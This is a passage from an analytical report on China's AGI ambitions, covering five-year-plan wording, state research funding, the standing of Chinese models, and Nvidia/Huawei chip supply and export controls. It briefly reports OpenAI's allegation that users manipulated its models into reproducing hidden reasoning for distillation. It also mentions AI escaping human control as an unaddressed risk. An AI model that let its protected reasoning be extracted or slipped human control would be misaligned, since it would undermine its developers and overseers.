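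In one part of the plan, universities are to set up urgently needed degree programmes in AI and integrated circuits in a 超常规 ("unconventional") way. Graduates could work on general AI, hospital software or chip design, so this wording supports a large AI workforce without favouring any of the three theories of Beijing's motives.

The passage on computing centres is more relevant to AGI. Officials are to 论证建设超大规模智算集群, roughly "study the case for building ultra-large AI computing clusters". EUCLERA translates the same two verbs as "conduct feasibility studies on the construction of" in the passage on the lunar station. The plan therefore leaves open whether China will build the kind of facility needed for the largest training runs. A leadership convinced that AGI was close would probably have decided this before approving a plan for the rest of the decade.

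The safety section contains nothing specific to general AI either. It provides for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. As aisafetychina notes, the only harms it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Emergency response could cover an AI system that escapes human control, but the section does not mention that danger.

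The chapters on employment suggest that officials expect a fairly ordinary labor market over the next few years. The government wants to keep urban unemployment below 5.5% and strengthen AI's "job-creation effects", and it plans to survey how AI affects jobs. These would be strange targets if officials expected machines to be capable of most human work by 2030. The targets may not reflect their real expectations, since official targets tend to be optimistic and leaders might hesitate to alarm the public by forecasting mass unemployment. Still, nothing in the economic chapters shows that planners have prepared for AGI to arrive within the plan's five years.

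### What a promise to "explore" commits the state to

According to its opening lines, the plan sets out the state's "strategic intentions" and the government's priorities. Those intentions now officially include general AI, for the first time in a five-year plan. A laboratory applying for public money can cite the clause, and a provincial governor who supports the laboratory can defend the decision by pointing to national policy.

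The clause does not oblige anyone to produce a result. Eight of the plan's 20 headline indicators are binding, and these cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy. The two closest to AI, growth in research spending and the digital economy's share of output, are only expectations. No indicator measures the ability of Chinese models.

The drafters used 探索 ("explore") throughout the plan, often for policies whose design or cost the leadership has not settled. Officials are to explore longer compulsory education, better ways to tax capital gains, computing centres outside China's normal customs and data rules, and a security system in which people, "digital humans" and robots work together. Some of these would be major changes. Longer compulsory education would affect millions of families, but it gets only half a sentence, as AGI does. Short "explore" clauses are a normal way to raise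 a large question that the government is not ready to answer. This weakens the argument of the person who raised the AGI clause in an online discussion and inferred from its brevity that the drafters probably did not understand what AGI would mean.

The box on AI+ uses slightly stronger language than the clause on general AI. It directs officials to 加快探索 ("speed up the exploration of") new methods of scientific research that use AI, while the clause on general AI does not call for speed.

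Earlier clauses of this kind give some idea of what may follow. The plan for 2016–2020 included a promise to explore long-term care insurance, which pays for the care of people who can no longer look after themselves. The government began trials in 15 cities in 2016. In the next plan, the verb became "steadily establish" (稳步建立), and in the 2026 plan, a decade after the first, it is "carry out" or "introduce widely" (推行). Progress on free-trade ports was faster. The Party congress of 2017 promised to explore them, Xi chose the island of Hainan for one the next year, and separate customs arrangements for the whole island began in December 2025.

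In 2013 the Party's Central Committee promised to explore a system of official residences for senior officials, but Beijing has not announced one since. These three cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that "explore" permits trials without guaranteeing a national programme. A city can find out within a few years whether care insurance is affordable and popular, whereas researchers disagree about what would count as progress towards general AI. Officials could therefore keep exploring it for a long time without having to decide whether to expand the work or stop it.

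The closest precedent for the 2026 clause is the Politburo's sentence of April 2023. Officials acted on that sentence quickly, but ChinaTalk found that they did so with small computing centres and local plans that emphasised practical uses. If officials treat the 2026 clause the same way, it will produce more research grants and local projects with "general AI" in their titles, and most of the money will still go to applications.

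Early signs from local government fit this pattern. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued in July to carry out the new five-year plan, opens with goals for 2030 that include "major breakthroughs" in core technologies, but it gives figures only for the size of the city's AI industry and the spread of AI devices and agents.

The leadership could raise the priority of general AI well before the next five-year plan in 2031. It launched AI+ in August 2025, a few months before the previous plan ended, and the Politburo can change direction at any of its regular meetings on the economy. A stronger verb in a Politburo readout or the premier's annual work report would be an early sign. The clearest would be "implement" (实施), because ministries would then have to name the people responsible and find the money. The plan reserves that verb for projects the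 state has already decided to carry out.

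## Frontier research: money, laboratories and the position of Chinese models

China has no single AGI programme that outsiders can see. Such a programme would need a large budget, tens of thousands of good chips and many of the country's best researchers, so it would be hard to hide. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there were no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. The state spreads its money over research institutes, ministry programmes, bank lending and investment funds, while companies build most of the strongest Chinese models.

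### The state laboratories

Hannas and colleagues identify two large blocs of state-funded AGI research. One centres on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which develops a multimodal model called Zidong Taichu with Huawei and a Wuhan institute that planned to recruit 200 researchers. The other brings together Peking University, Tsinghua University and BIGAI, Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing, to work on embodied AI. Chinese scientists have also linked AI to neuroscience since 2014, an approach that most Western developers of large models do not favour.

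Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which Gao Wen directs, has concentrated more on computing. In 2021 it helped Huawei train a Chinese language model on 2,048 Huawei chips. The model had 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, publishes a family of open-weight models called InternLM and studies AI safety.

These institutes no longer lead in large models. The third version of Zidong Taichu had a claimed 100 billion parameters in 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has 3 trillion, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, and the models are two years apart, but a thirtyfold difference suggests that Zidong Taichu's institute was not trying to compete on scale. BIGAI would not want to compete on scale,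 since Zhu thinks general AI should need little data.

### Programmes, banks and funds

The table combines ChinaTalk's figures for the first three programmes with a tally of AI investments by three state funds from a Chinese trade column on 新浪网, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

| Programme | Size | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI "megaproject" after the 2017 plan | About $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
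| Industry ministry's general AI projects, 2023 | Computing centres of 1,024 chips each | Training and testing models |
| Bank of China programme, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Finance for the whole AI industry |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Stakes in AI companies |
| China Internet Investment Fund, 2017 | 100 billion yuan planned, 30 billion paid in | 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI |
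| China Mobile's industry fund, 2022 | 26 billion yuan | 58 companies, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology or robotics |

The Bank of China's trillion yuan is by far the largest sum, but it is financing for industry rather than a research budget. The bank offers it as loans, bonds, leasing and insurance as well as equity, so companies will have to repay much of it. It covers chips, data, drones, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. Still, the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security" and named computing centres in the eight national hubs as a priority. ChinaTalk's sceptic replied that Chinese state banks dislike risk and would favour mature technology over a long shot such as AGI.

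The National AI Industry Investment Fund can invest only in AI. The industry and finance ministries set it up with money from the third round of the Big Fund, the state's chip fund. In October 2026 an industry ministry official said it had invested in "a batch of quality projects" but named none. Using company registrations and press reports, the news site Sina traced about 5.4 billion yuan of investment in 21 months, less than a tenth of the fund's total. The true figure may be higher, since the fund has never published a list of its investments. Its 13-year life also allows it to invest slowly, though a government that expected AGI within a few years would have good reason to speed it up.

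The portfolios are also broad. The China Internet Investment Fund, founded by the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry, has backed 13 AI chip makers, nine robotics companies and only six developers of large models. The national AI fund owns stakes in model companies, a cybersecurity firm and robot makers.

### The state as a shareholder

Central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the July conference in Shanghai. Companies planning to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can put off foreign customers and regulators.

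DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money to keep control of the company's direction, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The Big Fund did not lead the round, though some people had expected it to. The national AI fund took 0.28%.

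State companies took a larger part in the second round that autumn. Registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list China Mobile and China Telecom among investors in a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's money, which gives it an indirect stake of roughly 1.3% in DeepSeek. If the round raised the reported 105.5 billion yuan, China Mobile paid about 8 billion, more than all the spending traced to the national AI fund.

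Holders of stakes this size cannot outvote Liang, but the state has other ways to influence DeepSeek, including licences, electricity and access to chips. Graylin and colleagues think the company's valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support. If investors do expect this, DeepSeek has a reason to stay in favour with Beijing whoever owns its shares.

Moonshot took more state money relative to its size. In July 2026, it raised about $3.5 billion in a round led by the national AI fund. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) put its value at US$35 billion; the figure in the headline is in Singapore dollars. State-led funds also invested in Zhipu, a Beijing company that trades abroad as Z.ai, in March 2025. These investments give the state a share of the profits and a closer view of the companies' work, but they do not show that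 it chose what the companies would research.

### Chinese and American spending

The American lead in spending on compute has grown since early 2025, when Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years for data centres and other AI hardware, or about $17.5 billion a year. This was the largest such commitment by a private Chinese company. In 2024, Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital projects, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion.

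For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Amazon's 2024 spending was more than four times the yearly average in Alibaba's plan, and its 2026 budget is more than twelve times that average. Alibaba has since said it will exceed its plan, so the actual 2026 ratio is probably smaller.

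DeepSeek's second round was the largest venture financing for a Chinese AI company, but it was less than one month of Amazon's planned spending. DeepSeek sought the money mainly to pay for compute, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article expected leading Chinese models to grow from about 2 trillion parameters to between 5 and 8 trillion in 2027, which would multiply their computing costs.

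These figures compare companies, not countries. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and the Chinese figures leave out ByteDance, Tencent and others. Chinese laboratories also rent American chips in foreign data centres, where the cost counts as another party's investment. Even so, no publicly known Chinese state programme comes near the scale of American corporate spending. The four American companies together plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, whereas the Bank of China's programme averages $28 billion a year.

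### Who sets the goals

Liang sets DeepSeek's goals. According to Jiang's source, he told investors in May 2026 that the company was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent. He also repeated that its aim was AGI. Many founders talk to investors about AGI, but few have put in 20 billion yuan, as Liang did, to stop shareholders from changing the plan. His investment is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than his words are, though it shows his own ambitions and not Beijing's.

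Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, have also presented AGI as the purpose of their companies. Tang said Zhipu's AGI research covered superintelligence and "superalignment", which means keeping AI that is more capable than people under human control. He wanted to "plan for AGI based on large models" and to lead the world.

In a September 2025 speech, Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, also described AI that improves itself as the last of three stages on the way to superintelligence. AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting in the world, and finally goes through "self-iteration", in which it learns from raw data about the physical world and improves its own design. If that stage works, it would strengthen the case for a race, but Wu presented it as a forecast for the industry and did not ask the state to reach it before the Americans.

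The people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai were more practical. Chinese laboratories generally understood AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Work towards such a goal is hard to distinguish from work on a better product. DeepSeek was adding images and other media to its models because it thought AGI would require them.

Officials seem to have left these choices to the companies. The reported pressure on DeepSeek after R1 was about hardware. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), the authorities pushed the company to train its next model on Chinese chips. That pressure fits the control view better than the AGI view.

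### How far behind the Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best American models on sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi scored 337, a level first reached by a publicly available proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

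The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December, so China leads among models that anyone can download.

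A gap in points can change even faster. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, after new American releases, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The race could therefore have seemed nearly level in October and lopsided in December, although the Chinese model had not changed.

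Other Chinese models are harder to assess. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index in October, but developers use the name "Flash" for models designed more for speed and low price than for maximum ability, so the ranking may understate what DeepSeek can do. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November and presented it as a rival to the best American models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Raschka's comparison does not cover Qwen4-Max because Alibaba kept the weights private.

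Test scores also miss some of what has changed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with the same tests, because each test suits the period in which it was written. It says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its money. Kimi K3 was only about a month closer to the frontier than R1 by Raschka's measure, but it was far more useful.

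All of these comparisons leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves, which would count most in a race to AGI.

### Training on American models' answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. It is an ordinary technique when a company applies it to its own models, but American companies object when rivals distill their models without permission, often through large numbers of false accounts. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic have between them accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu of doing this.

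The most specific recent charge came on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that users had manipulated its models into reproducing their protected reasoning, which the company hides from customers. This reasoning is valuable to a rival because it shows how a model reaches its answers. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

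OpenAI first observed this campaign in the first week of July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, so the activity OpenAI saw cannot have contributed much to that model. It could have helped more with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further. Earlier distillation that OpenAI did not detect could have helped both models.

Moonshot replies that K3 improved because of the company's own designs. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, repeats this and lists the designs, which include a new training algorithm and a more efficient way for the model to handle long texts. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. Neither point rules out distillation. A better design helps a model learn more from its training data, but some of that data could still come from an American model, and Moonshot could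 have collected it before the companies strengthened their defences.

DeepSeek replied, in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. By that account, some borrowing was unavoidable for any company that trained on the recent web.

If the charges are true, Chinese models are less independent than they look. A distilled model, like a downloaded one, keeps working whatever Washington decides. But distilling its successor could become harder, because American companies can block accounts, hide more of their models' reasoning or keep their best models off the market. The commission sees a paradox in Beijing pressing companies to use Chinese chips while applying no similar pressure over how they train their models.

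That dependence would matter most to a country that wanted to reach AGI first, because at some point it would have nobody ahead to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat several leading American models on the Intelligence Index at launch, so Moonshot can evidently do more than imitate any one of them. How far it would have got without the outputs of American models is unknown.

### Weak belief or a spread of bets

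Analysts draw opposite conclusions from how thinly the state spreads its research money. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, see it as consistent with weak belief in AGI. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the top leaders may not see AGI as a desirable goal. Officials with these opinions would fund some research and put most of their effort into the economy.

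The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission instead calls the approach a "deliberate hedge". Its staff argue that the five-year plan names several technical routes because American export controls have left China short of compute. A country that cannot win by building the largest clusters has more to gain from methods that need fewer chips. The staff also think the leadership has adopted the view of leading Chinese scientists that pursuing several routes offers the best chance of reaching the frontier. They base this on the wording of a short passage in the plan, which is thin evidence of what leaders believe about a technical dispute.

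In a real hedge, the routes would differ, each would get enough money for a fair trial, and someone would compare the results and move money to the winners. China Mobile's fund has come close to this in quantum computing, where its nine investments cover nearly all the main ways of building a quantum computer. In AI the routes do differ, with large models at the Institute of Automation, embodied agents at BIGAI and brain-inspired systems elsewhere.

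The funding is less well suited to pursuing several routes to AGI. Inexpensive methods can share a budget with little loss, but large models improve with scale, so splitting their chips among many sites can ruin the experiment. The industry ministry's small computing centres could not test whether scaling leads to AGI. There is also no public sign of an office that compares the routes and decides which deserve more funding.

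By late 2026, however, DeepSeek and Moonshot had raised billions of dollars to pay for the expensive route of scaling up large models, while state institutes worked on alternatives that private investors would hesitate to fund. The state holds small stakes in the leading companies, so it can benefit if they succeed without paying most of the cost. This makes the hedge more plausible than it was in early 2025, even if nobody in Beijing designed it. Ministries, cities and state companies each have their own funds and reasons to invest, and would have produced a scattered portfolio anyway.

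The two explanations are also compatible, because weak belief in AGI could be the reason for the hedge. A leadership that thought AGI possible but distant would place several small bets and wait. The size of the bets is then the better guide to how seriously officials take AGI, and so far the state has spent little on research compared with chips.

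## Chips: the choice between foreign performance and domestic supply

China depends on foreign companies more for chips than for any other part of AI. Its laboratories design their own models and it can generate the electricity they need, but no Chinese company can yet make a training chip as good as Nvidia's. When the United States offered to let Nvidia sell some of its chips to China again in 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government had to choose between buying better chips immediately and protecting the market for its own chipmakers.

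### What a training chip does

To train a language model, developers give it text with the next word hidden, compare its guess with the real word, and adjust billions of parameters slightly so that later guesses improve. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition, which a training chip performs on thousands of small circuits at once.

Those circuits are on a piece of silicon called the logic die. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the parameters and feed them to the logic die. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter too. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, usually takes far fewer chips working together.

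Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, compared Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia at each stage.

| Stage | At the frontier | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second | Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2 quadrillion |
| Manufacture | TSMC of Taiwan fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre | SMIC of Shanghai fits about 113 million |
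| Memory | South Korean and American companies make the best HBM | CXMT, the largest Chinese maker, is about two generations behind |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA, which most AI developers already use | Huawei's CANN, which is years behind |

Manufacturing accounts for much of the gap in the first row. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore has to print each fine pattern in several passes on older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made replacements for the advanced machines until after 2030.

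Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year. About half will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply, and about a third will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Only about 240,000 will use HBM and have a fully Chinese supply chain. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also contained logic dies from TSMC, so many of the chips that Chinese officials count as domestic are only partly "independent and controllable".

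Software is harder to measure, but DeepSeek's experience shows how much it matters. The company tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

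Chinese chips compare much better with Nvidia's for inference than for training. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best version of the Ascend 950 will cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two can read the same amount of data from memory per dollar. A model generating an answer spends most of its time reading memory, so Huawei's disadvantage in arithmetic matters less than it does in training.

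### Linking 8,192 chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, joins 8,192. In the Atlas 950, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods.

On paper, one SuperPoD can do as much low-precision arithmetic as about 17 Nvidia racks, though it takes up 128 racks. Actual performance depends on how well the chips communicate. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can send data to every other at full speed. Huawei cannot offer this across thousands of chips, so data crossing the SuperPoD passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises one terabyte a second per chip, but this is how fast a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach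 a distant chip more slowly.

Many Chinese developers build mixture-of-experts models, which suit this design. Engineers can spread a model's specialised parts, or experts, over many chips, and most messages between the chips are tiny, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. But Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge the SuperPoD, and Epoch AI thinks there is too little evidence from real workloads to assume that it closes the gap.

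Better connections also can't make up for a shortage of chips. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce about 1% as much as Nvidia in 2028. That forecast leaves out smuggled memory, chips with slower memory (half of Huawei's units in 2026) and all other Chinese designers. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be at most 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

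Huawei may do somewhat better than this. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company presented a faster schedule for its next chips in September 2026, but they still think it is unlikely to catch up.

### How Beijing limited Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US tightened its export rules in 2023. The chip has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but faster memory, so it is poor for training and good for inference. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July.

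Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or switch it off, which Nvidia denied. In the following weeks, officials pressed companies to explain why they needed H20s when Chinese chips were available. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

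The security worry may have been sincere, since members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Chinese officials also had a political reason to object, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology.

According to news reports in November 2025, officials told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Private companies could still use Nvidia chips in their own centres.

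The H200 was a harder case because it is as fast as the H100, has more memory, and remains better for training than any Chinese chip. After a summit with Xi in 2025, President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved customers. Washington began considering applications individually in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

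Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200. In July 2026, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for limited numbers to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. The first deliveries followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Ten buyers could therefore have obtained up to a million chips under the American licences, at least five times as many as Beijing was reportedly ready to admit.

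By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission, according to two unnamed people. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for only 120,000 chips even at a low price of $20,000 each. Either most of the stockpile came from earlier sales or other sellers, or the estimate is too high.

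On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. Until then, the US government does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

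Chinese companies wanted more American chips than they got. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special permission from Washington. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Demand was probably lower than the orders suggest, because the companies may have asked for more than they needed, expecting to receive only a fraction.

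### Money for Chinese chipmakers

While Beijing limited imports, it put more money into Chinese production. The third round of the Big Fund began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, more than the first two rounds combined. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and the six biggest state banks supplied about a third of the money. By the end of 2024 the fund had assigned 164 billion yuan to two smaller funds that invest in chip companies.

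News reports in December 2025 said officials were considering a further package of 200 to 500 billion yuan ($28–70 billion) for 2026. The wide range suggests they had not settled the details, and a sum under discussion is much weaker evidence than money already paid in. Even the lower figure would be more than three times the size of the national fund for AI companies.

Local governments support the buyers of chips as well as the makers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the subsidy removes one reason to prefer Nvidia. It also commits local governments to paying for the extra power for as long as Chinese chips remain less efficient.

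### Training in other countries' data centres

For much of this period, Chinese laboratories could avoid both governments' restrictions by renting Nvidia chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* estimate that Chinese companies would have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The table compares these figures with other quantities on the same scale.

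| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world | About 1.1 million |
| Foreign compute rented by Chinese companies in 2026 | About 1 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing was reportedly ready to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
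| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | 81,000 |

If these estimates are right, Chinese companies rented more computing power abroad in 2026 than Huawei produced that year. Despite its self-reliance in chips, China depended heavily on foreign data centres for frontier training, and Washington could easily exploit that dependence.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

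The rule scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and applies to data centres whose chips total more than 12 million. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold, which is low given that frontier training takes tens of thousands. Providers cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several linked sites, because it adds the sites together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

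Moonshot AI felt the effects in the week of the announcement, when it dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company was already short of compute. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all.

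Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Kimi model started 64 days behind the best American models, as K3.1 Pro did by Raschka's measure, and no other Chinese laboratory did better, China's lag just before each release would reach about eight months on a six-month schedule and fourteen months on a yearly one.

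Smuggling could replace some of the lost compute. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server held the usual eight chips, the deal would have provided about 640 H100-equivalents, so a laboratory would need dozens of such deals for a frontier training run.

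### What Chinese chips can already do

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured its cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much power its equipment could use, and then estimated which Huawei chips would fill it. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

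Horinger is still large enough for serious training. But it is a weak example of self-reliance, because many 910Cs contain Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory. It also isn't good evidence that Beijing is concentrating its compute on a single effort, since by August 2026 the site had used about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

DeepSeek's recent experience is more encouraging for Beijing. In December 2026 the company said that Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also published the software it uses, which will make it easier for others to do the same. However, this is inference, where Huawei is strongest, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 was a harder job.

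There is some evidence that Chinese chips can now handle large training runs too. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan is right, frontier training on Chinese chips is now possible, though slower and more expensive. Beijing's import limits would then delay China's laboratories but not prevent them from training frontier models.

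### Racing, insurance and the protection of an industry

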